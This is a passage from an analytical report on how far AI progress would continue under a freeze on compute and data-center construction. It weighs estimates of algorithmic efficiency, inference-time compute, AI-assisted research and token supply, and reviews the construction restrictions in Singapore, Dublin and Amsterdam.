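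Two years under a perfect cap on training FLOP would still bring roughly 10 to 13 months' worth of ordinary progress, about half the usual pace. This assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly during a freeze as before it, and researchers disagree about that.

### How researchers estimate the rate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's performance from its scale and date. When a newer model beat an older one of the same scale, they attributed the difference to algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The range was 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. But they found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance over the period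 than algorithms had.

The range is wide partly because newer models are also bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of date from that of size. In a later critique, Whitfill argued that correcting for this could shrink the total gain about tenfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then described each model's capability as

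capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this calculation, k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with an unchanged training recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in compute but share a recipe. The average k across the families was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

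That figure depends on 12 Llama models from one company. The estimated yearly gain is 4-fold from the Llama 2 family alone and 20-fold from Llama 3.1, with a full range of 1-fold to 50-fold. The central estimate rose to 9-fold when Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models.

Their result can also be read as a forecast of progress under a freeze. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, and better algorithms would have added about 0.3 of that at fixed compute. That is 54% of the usual pace, in line with the calculation above. But the estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so progress at fixed compute could be anywhere from about a fifth of the usual pace to almost all of it.

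The two estimates differ for reasons besides noise. The newer one covers the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, which another estimate equates to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That may have been a one-time jump. Benchmarks also reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which a measure of text prediction mostly does not capture.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist gave outsiders a rare look at pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's models and proposes it as a shared measure of progress. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the calculation takes the negative logarithm of that probability.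 The average over many words, or word fragments, is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower loss means the model predicts text better.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from about 40% to 47%.

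Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

Loss could fall faster because of better algorithms, more compute, or both, and the chart plots loss only against date. Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, the chart can't show how much progress would continue under a freeze.

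One explanation gives much of the credit to compute. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power for bigger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model released around the break as two years of research arriving together. This explanation seems at least as plausible as a sudden burst of new ideas.

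If gw is right, OpenAI has already gone through something like a small freeze of its own, with mixed results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pretraining progress apparently stalled when its scale stopped growing, although some of the algorithmic gains may have gone into making models cheaper. Yet the models became much more capable over those years through reinforcement learning and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI could also use the research from the stalled years as soon as it scaled up. Some research done during a construction freeze might likewise lead to progress later, once computing power grew again.

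The loss data also have problems. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments, and that the test set is small. Broader capability indexes don't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested, to explain the difference, that models vary in how well they use long outputs, but this is only a hypothesis.

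Anthropic has provided more direct evidence. In the post revealing that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Claude models use. If those overestimates have grown over time, methods like Ho and colleagues' would underestimate how much of the gain came from algorithms rather than compute.

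This is probably the best evidence that a lot of progress would continue under a cap on training compute. It isn't proof, because 10^26 FLOP is only an upper limit. Anthropic could have increased its training compute ninefold, from 10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP, and stayed under it.

Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns about a limit on pretraining loss. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The second concern would apply equally to a construction freeze.

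### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that an algorithmic improvement yields the same gain for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important innovations. If they are right, some apparent algorithmic progress results from growing compute, and a freeze would stop that part too.

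They began by trying to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found between 2012 and 2023. Using small models, they removed or replaced one modern technique at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), produced a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, so the techniques' benefits overlap. Adding generous estimates from other papers for techniques they hadn't tested still left the total under 100-fold.

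They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. This gap widened as the models grew. A Transformer without its later refinements also needed more compute than the current version, but by about the same factor at every size.

Extending these curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gave the following:

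| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. The reconstruction is still a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. Better data, errors in the curves, or many smaller techniques might explain the gap.

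Algorithmic progress can look faster than it is when efficiency gains depend on scale. If a developer with a mixture-of-experts Transformer invented nothing more and only trained bigger versions each year, its algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but not at all measured against an ordinary Transformer. A freeze would eliminate this kind of progress completely.

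Suppose a freeze had started in 2017, when the Transformer appeared. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at that year's compute levels. Their figures imply an advantage of at least 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7) at 2023 levels. Developers stuck at the 2017 scale would have gained the 77-fold improvement but missed a further factor of about 17. Under a freeze, developers would therefore still benefit from a scale-dependent idea, but they would miss the extra benefit it brings as runs get larger.

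A freeze could also leave developers short of compute, with fewer chances to discover techniques that help only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

### How far the small experiments reach

The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the curves are extrapolated far beyond that size. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and that better tuning might have improved the LSTM's results. The period they cover also ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

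A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the experiments left out most of what makes recent models efficient. It lists techniques from DeepSeek's and Kimi's published designs, such as splitting a model into hundreds of small experts, compressing its working memory, and predicting several words at once. This is a fair criticism of the claim that small improvements add up to little, but a weaker one of the claim about scale, because some of the missing techniques may also work better in large models.

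Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment closer to the conditions of a freeze. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two, holding compute fixed at up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.9-fold a year.

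| What researchers compared | Training compute | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 and 2023, small models | 10^16 FLOP | 1.3× |
| Methods and data of 2019 and 2025 | 10^19 FLOP | 1.9× |
| Methods of 2012 and 2023, extrapolated | 1.3×10^22 FLOP | 2.1× |
| Frontier models, by benchmark score | Rising each year | 6× |

At a fixed amount of compute, gains have been around twofold a year or less, well below the sixfold estimate for the frontier. The gains also seem to grow with compute, which suggests that a freeze at today's scale would allow more progress than one at 10^19 FLOP. But the rows cover different years and techniques, so they are only weak evidence of this pattern.

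Patel and Han also explain why model design may matter more than their 3.7-fold figure implies. Much design research aimed to keep huge training runs from breaking down, so that developers could use more compute, rather than to save compute. Under a freeze, developers would need less of this work, and researchers could turn to efficiency. But the gains from better data may be smaller for frontier models, which have enough capacity to learn from messy text. Good text could also run short if synthetic data doesn't work well.

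Developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for the training budget alone, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Under a freeze, a developer short of training compute could instead train a larger model on less data. The developer would get more capability from the same FLOP but pay more for every answer, which might be worthwhile for a model it used only for its own research.

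Davidson accepts that many algorithms depend on scale but thinks the effect on companies' own measurements is small. The LSTM comparison spans a decade in which compute grew enormously, whereas a company probably compares its new recipe with one from a few months earlier. Compute hardly changes in that time, so nearly all of the measured gain comes at fixed compute. If companies see large gains this way, most of those gains should still be possible under a freeze. The argument is good, but it rests on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

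### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, and developers use far more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Kaplan, who attributes most recent progress to better algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A strict freeze would limit the number of experiments as well as the size of models.

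AI systems now do part of the research, and they might offset this by proposing better experiments, writing the code faster and wasting fewer runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by people and AI. With compute fixed, doubling the labor speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, and ten times the labor speeds it up by a factor of about 3.5. OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.2-fold in 2025. By this formula, a lab that missed a year of such growth would need about 2.6 times as much research labor to make up for it.

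That is a lot, but it may be achievable. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry summarized on METR's *Notes* page, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher can do. If researchers' output doubled again every year, that would cover most of the shortfall.

The formula probably overstates what AI labor can contribute. It allows enough labor to replace any amount of compute, but Tadepalli also says that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. If experiments are a bottleneck, more ideas are worth little when there are already more than the available chips can test. AI researchers also run on the same chips as the experiments, so a developer with a fixed number of chips would have to divide them between the two.

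How much AI has sped up research is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and, by Tadepalli's account, attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company good reason to buy more compute for them, and that counting this compute cuts AI's share to less than half. If so, limits on research compute would work better than METR's figure suggests.

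The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI caused the acceleration at all. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Such a one-time gain would not show what AI researchers could do during a freeze.

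OpenAI expects much more from them. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Mathematics may be a poor guide, though, because an AI system can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new training method requires training runs. Improvements to data may be easier to automate. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past gains came from trying different collections of text and seeing which worked, and AI agents could do that in bulk, even with fairly small models.

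### What each view predicts

Nobody in this debate has published a forecast for a construction freeze, but their evidence implies roughly the following if training and research compute both stayed flat:

| View | Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gains don't depend on scale | 3× to 6× | 9× to 36× |
| Most gains depend on growing compute | About 2×, then slowing | Up to 4× |
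| AI makes up for the missing compute | Above 6× | More than 36× |

With twofold gains, two years of a freeze would bring only five or six months of ordinary progress. The freeze would then seriously slow capability growth but still not cap it. If AI researchers can find better methods without more compute, the same freeze might hardly be noticeable. The middle of this range, around threefold, seems the most reasonable guess. Fixed-compute studies of small models probably understate the gains available at frontier scale, while the sixfold estimate includes some benefits of growing compute and perhaps the one-time jump from reasoning models.

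A developer could narrow the range by training models with its best recipe from each of the last three years, using the same compute for each run, say 10^25 FLOP. A million H100e at 35% utilization could complete one run in only about eight hours. If each year's recipe needed only a sixth as much compute as the previous year's to reach the same capability, rapid progress wouldn't depend on larger runs. If it needed half as much, most of the apparent progress at the frontier would have come from scale. Repeating the runs at 10^24 FLOP would show whether the gains shrink in smaller models.

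This test would not show how quickly new ideas would arrive with fewer experiments. To measure that, outsiders would need several years of figures on research compute, AI's share of the work and the resulting gains. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of how the company divides its compute and how much of its research AI performs. If a lab's research compute levelled off for a year but its efficiency gains at fixed training compute continued at the old rate, that would be strong evidence that AI labor can substitute for new data centers.

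## More computation when models are used

A developer that can't train a larger model can still use more computation on each task its existing model performs. This doesn't require a new building or a better training method, and the federal bill wouldn't restrict it. But this inference-time compute runs on the same chips as the developer's other computing, and the developer pays for it again with every task.

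### How extra computation improves an answer

A model can use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. It writes one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter in use. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, uses 32 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). A 1,000-token answer therefore takes roughly 6×10^13 operations. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning first, the total is about a hundred times higher. The extra tokens let it break the problem into steps, check its results and abandon an approach that isn't working.

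A model can also attempt the same problem many times while a program or another model checks the results and picks the best one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance of selecting a successful result from n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate of one attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
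| 10% | 19% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are less independent than this because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and more attempts don't help with a problem it can never solve. The benefit also depends heavily on how well the answers can be checked. A computer can reliably test code or verify a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable test for a business plan.

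Developers can also put several agents on one job. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In a team, one agent divides the work, others do the parts at the same time, and another may review the results. Each agent has to read the relevant material itself, so ten agents use roughly ten times as many tokens as one.

In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs a visual-puzzle test, tried an early version of OpenAI's o3 with different amounts of computation. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation. The extra computation halved the failures, but each tenfold increase added only about five percentage points to the score. Later models have reached similar scores at a small fraction of the cost.

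Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures of capability, reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers began using longer reasoning, more inference compute and heavier reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the trends don't show how much each contributed.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so extra attempts may account for much of the gain on the other measures. Developers also may not have trained their models for that kind of task. Progress on Epoch AI's main capability index has stayed fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November that was above the trend for reasoning models.

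### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning uses extra attempts to improve the model. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, enough training on its successes may teach it to solve similar problems on the first try, so the developer no longer needs to run the other 99.

Generating the attempts is inference, even though it happens during training. Counting only the updates to the model would have missed 80% of the compute in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project. "Training compute" should therefore include all the attempts, both failed and successful.

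Developers rarely disclose how much of a model's training compute goes to reinforcement learning. The best public indication for a frontier model is probably still a chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. If half of a model's training compute went to reinforcement learning, and generating answers took four-fifths of that half, then generating answers would take 40% of all training compute. The split at other companies could be very different.

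Generating attempts during reinforcement learning takes much the same software as answering customers' questions, which makes it easier to use the chips that serve customers for training when demand is low. Reinforcement learning also makes progress harder to track from outside because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't cover that stage.

### Buying capability at the time of use

Inference-time compute might substitute for larger training runs. One estimate equates the arrival of reasoning models to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or about 17 months of growth at the historical rate of fivefold a year. Under a freeze, a developer could try to gain more capability in the same way, with longer reasoning and more attempts.

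Using more computation per answer works best for a company that wants one very valuable result, such as a mathematical proof or a faster training algorithm. It can easily afford to use a thousand times the usual computation on that problem. Better training, by contrast, improves every answer, and the developer pays for it only once. If a company gave every customer's request 172 times as much computation, as in the o3 test, the same chips could handle fewer than 1% of the requests.

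A freeze would therefore limit how many people and agents could get the best results from a given model at the same time, but it would do little to limit the best single result a developer can get from that model.

### Supply and demand for tokens

To estimate the supply, Epoch AI imagined that every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6. These 3.4 million Nvidia chips provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

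To serve a request, chips first process the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory before each token. A rack of 72 chips fetches Kimi's parameters in just under a thousandth of a second. One fetch can serve many users, so providers process requests in batches. In theory, a rack benefits from adding users up to about 870 at once with 8,000-token prompts, but only up to about 130 with 25,000-token prompts.

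Epoch AI then adjusted the calculation to match 111 real tests, in which chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

| Prompt length | Answer length | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens, for long agent sessions | 1,000 tokens | 500 million |

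For a model of fixed size, Epoch AI expects this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips.

Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has the total for all providers. I/O Fund, an investment research firm, reports somewhat slower growth more recently. It says that Google's monthly total grew sevenfold in the year to May 2026, and that use of Google's Gemini models rose 120% in six months, which would be just under fivefold over a year. Even that rate is faster than the growth in supply.

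As another check, Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could easily meet that demand if prompts were short, but could not meet the upper end of the range if prompts were very long.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts, but calls its estimates highly uncertain. Actual traffic was still far below the theoretical supply of 20 billion output tokens per second. All providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second, most of them probably input. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, about 560 million of those were output. The real margin is much smaller, because many of the chips counted in that supply are used for research, and Epoch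 AI thinks the leading models are larger than Kimi K2.6.

A freeze would make this margin run out sooner, whatever its size. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year. If supply stopped growing, the ratio would rise tenfold each year, and the margin would run out in a little under half the time. A US freeze would have a smaller effect than this, because other countries could keep adding chips.

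Anthropic has already cut usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at quieter times. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes developers who see rate limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of a shortage. Companies may also have commercial reasons to block other firms' tools, so the blocks are weaker evidence of a shortage than the quota cuts.

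### Why capacity for agents has grown faster than compute

Jason Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, that capacity for agentic inference (running agents) had grown 4.6-fold while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The supply of inference therefore looks better than computing capacity alone would suggest. Computing capacity here is the combined peak speed of the chips at 8-bit precision, the same basis as H100-equivalents. To get inference capacity, Li weighted chip sales by an index of how well each chip runs models. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

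Memory matters so much because running an agent requires storing a long record of its work. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, the record for a 128,000-token session takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the model and roughly 2,900 such sessions. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations can force an operator to move some of these records to slower memory, which may leave the chips idle while the records load. A new chip with more and faster memory can therefore run many more agents even if its arithmetic is only slightly faster.

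After a year, the average unit of peak computing speed could do about 1.8 times as much agent work (4.6 divided by 2.6). A strict freeze would therefore block more capacity for agents than the H100e figures suggest. Under a looser freeze that allowed new chips in existing halls, replacing old chips would increase a developer's capacity to run agents more than its capacity to train models.

The 4.6-fold growth is still below the sevenfold to tenfold growth in tokens. But it is close to Gemini's roughly fivefold rate, so the gap may be narrower than it looked in May.

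### Who would run short first

A frontier developer's own researchers would probably be among the last to run short of computing power. At the rate for long agent sessions, a million H100e of GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6 could produce about 59 million output tokens per second. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest acceptable speed for a user, and at that speed the chips could run 1.7 million agents at once. Even if a frontier model needed ten times as much hardware as Kimi K2.6, a laboratory with a thousand researchers could run 170 agents for each of them.

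Researchers might still want more computing power. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI's researchers have been increasing their use of coding agents at that rate, measured at the prices customers would pay. Use that doubled every month for a year would grow about 4,000-fold, which no fixed fleet could support for long. Developers could draw on a lot of computing power before cutting service to customers, though. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

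A freeze would do much more to limit the total number of agents working in the economy. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips manufacturers could make from projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip could run. Running today's most capable models around the clock, the chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That is about 33 million to 167 million agents, at 168 hours a week per agent and 40 per employee. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the figure would be about 1.9 billion.

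All those chips need data centers to run in, and Li and Bye note that data-center construction could delay their use. A freeze might therefore do more for people who worry about AI replacing workers than for people who worry about what the most advanced laboratory can do in private.

Falling costs would offset part of the shortage. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes models use more inference. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees but says the inference cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of the debate. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 next year. Epoch AI has also published estimates ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

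Part of this decline comes from newer chips, which a strict freeze would keep out of US data centers. Removing a 40% yearly improvement in hardware leaves a decline of about 3.6- to 7-fold a year, mostly because smaller models come to match older, larger ones and because models are run more efficiently. Each year, the same chips could therefore do several times as much work at today's quality as the year before. During a freeze, ordinary users would probably still get better answers, while the newest and largest models would become expensive and go mainly to customers with the most valuable work.

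### Harnesses, tools and prompts

Some improvements to AI systems need very few chips. According to one argument about moratoria, capability is a stack of six layers, and a freeze affects only the lower three: pretraining, later training such as reinforcement learning, and inference-time compute.

The layer above them is the harness, the software around a model that lets it run commands, edit files and try again after an error. The next layer is context, everything the model reads before it starts work, including prompts and instructions. The top layer is the digital environment, such as databases and websites that people design for agents to use. Engineers can improve all of these with text files and ordinary code, which a government could hardly restrict.

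*Inference Inflection*, a summary of industry news, credits harness engineering with raising a score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77%, which removes about a quarter of the failures. In early tests, agents' success rates rose by around 16 percentage points when people gave them written instructions for a type of task. Better checking tools may help even more, since a reliable checker lets a developer improve results by running more attempts.

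The argument has several caveats. The largest gains may come first, so this work might make a fixed model two or three times as useful, but not ten times. Searching for better prompts and testing teams of agents also takes a lot of inference, so a freeze would slow that work somewhat. Large teams of agents may not work well until the models themselves are more capable, in which case a freeze on training would also indirectly limit progress in the upper layers to some extent. Someone can accept the whole argument and still support a moratorium, because limiting the lower layers could make runaway self-improvement much less likely.

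Most of these improvements would happen even without a freeze, so they aren't in themselves a way around one. Engineers are already improving harnesses while their colleagues train larger models, and a better harness adds to what a better model can do. A freeze that slowed only the lower layers would therefore still leave AI systems less capable than they would otherwise have been. The upper layers would make up for lost training only if the freeze made them improve faster, for example because a company moved engineers from its next large training run to its agent software.

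Some harness gains also depend on chips. If a new harness scores higher because it makes five times as many attempts, the developer needs five times the inference capacity to offer that performance to the same number of customers. A harness that gets the same result from fewer tokens reduces the capacity needed, and developers would have much more reason to build that kind during a freeze.

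## What happened to capacity in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam have each restricted data-center construction, and their records give some idea of how long capacity keeps growing after a freeze begins. None adopted a freeze as strict as the one in the federal bill. All three let developers finish projects that had reached a certain stage, which differed from place to place.

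| Place | What the authorities held back | Period | What could go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | State land for data centers | 2019 to 2022 | Projects already authorized |
| Dublin | New grid connections | From November 2021 | Data centers with a connection contract |
| Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer | Building permits and changes of use | One year from July 2019 | Projects already under way |

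### Singapore

Singapore's government used its control of land to pause data-center construction. It stopped releasing State land for data centers and paused their development on existing State land, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to a parliamentary question. The government had told the industry about the pause in 2019, after a steep rise in approvals. In the five years to early 2021, officials approved 14 data centers on industrial State land with 768 megawatts of IT capacity (power for the computers alone), up from 12 with 307 megawatts in the previous five years.

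Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial* reports that companies could still build what Singapore's government had authorized before the pause. They also completed some expansions, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

Singapore's data centers used 3.40 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, the first full year of the pause, up 24% from 2.75 in 2019, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *MCI response to PQ on data on total carbon emissions* (2021). According to a footnote, some 2020 figures cover only January to July. The 3.40 figure probably covers the whole year, because it is 6.7% of full-year consumption in the Energy Market Authority's data, close to the ministry's "approximately 7%". Shops, offices and other services used 4% less electricity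 in 2020 than in 2019.

Much of this growth could have come from filling data centers that were already open. Using 3.40 terawatt-hours in a year is an average of 387 megawatts. In 2021, Singapore had more than 70 data centers with about 1,000 megawatts of IT capacity, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). If the two ministries were counting the same sites, customers were using less than 40% of the available power and could have doubled their use without a new building.

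*MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, reports that total capacity exceeded 1.4 gigawatts by February 2026. That is about 400 megawatts more than the 2021 figure, but the two may not be comparable, because the 2021 figure covers IT capacity and the newer one covers "total" capacity. If the newer figure includes cooling and other overhead, and these add 40%, the same 1,000 megawatts of computers would count as 1,400, so the change in definition could account for the apparent growth. If the growth is real, at least 320 megawatts would have come from older approvals, since the government had awarded only about 80 megawatts of new capacity by then.

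There was probably still some real growth. According to the Energy Market Authority's *Energy Consumption*, electricity use by information and communications businesses rose 12.3% in 2024, about three times the national rate, though that category also includes businesses other than data centers.

The pause ended in July 2022, when two government agencies, the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, invited companies to compete for new capacity. EDB said it wanted energy-efficient data centers that would strengthen Singapore's position as a regional hub. A year later, the agencies chose four operators to share about 80 megawatts (EDB, 2023). A second round in August 2026 gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia (EDB, 2026). That round drew more than 20 proposals. The winners must get at least half of their power from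 green sources. The agencies will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

Singapore plans to add at least 300 megawatts in the near term but has set no upper limit, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Limits on Singapore's Total Data Centre Capacity* (2026). eWeek's *Singapore's AI Infrastructure Push* reports that it has also reserved land on Jurong Island for a data-center park of up to 700 megawatts. The August awards are provisional, and the winners still have to build the data halls.

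### Dublin

Ireland restricted grid connections rather than building permits. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, issued its first policy for data centers in June 2019 and revised it in July 2020. The policy covered flexible demand in crowded parts of the grid and guaranteed a data center's full supply only after the owner installed generators on site (DLA Piper, 2026).

Ireland's rules became much tighter on November 23, 2021 (Oireachtas, 2024). The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid companies to consider whether an applicant's site was in a constrained area before taking the application further. The responsible minister told parliament the following April that the decision "did not impose a moratorium" (Oireachtas, *Data Centres*, 2022). But *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William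 Fry, calls the result a "de facto data centre connection moratorium".

Ireland has the best data of the three places. Its Central Statistics Office publishes the metered electricity consumption of data centers for every year since 2015. The figures are national, but most of the country's data-center capacity is around Dublin.

| Year | Data-center electricity (GWh) | Change on previous year | Share of all metered electricity |
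|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | – | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | +20% | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | +19% | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | +24% | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | +14% | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | +22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | +32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | +31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | +20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | +10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | +10% | 23% |

In the first full year after the regulator's direction, data centers' electricity use grew 31%, almost the same rate as the year before. Growth slowed later, but consumption still rose by a tenth each year. By 2025, data centers were using 91% more electricity than in 2021, compared with a 3% increase for all other users.

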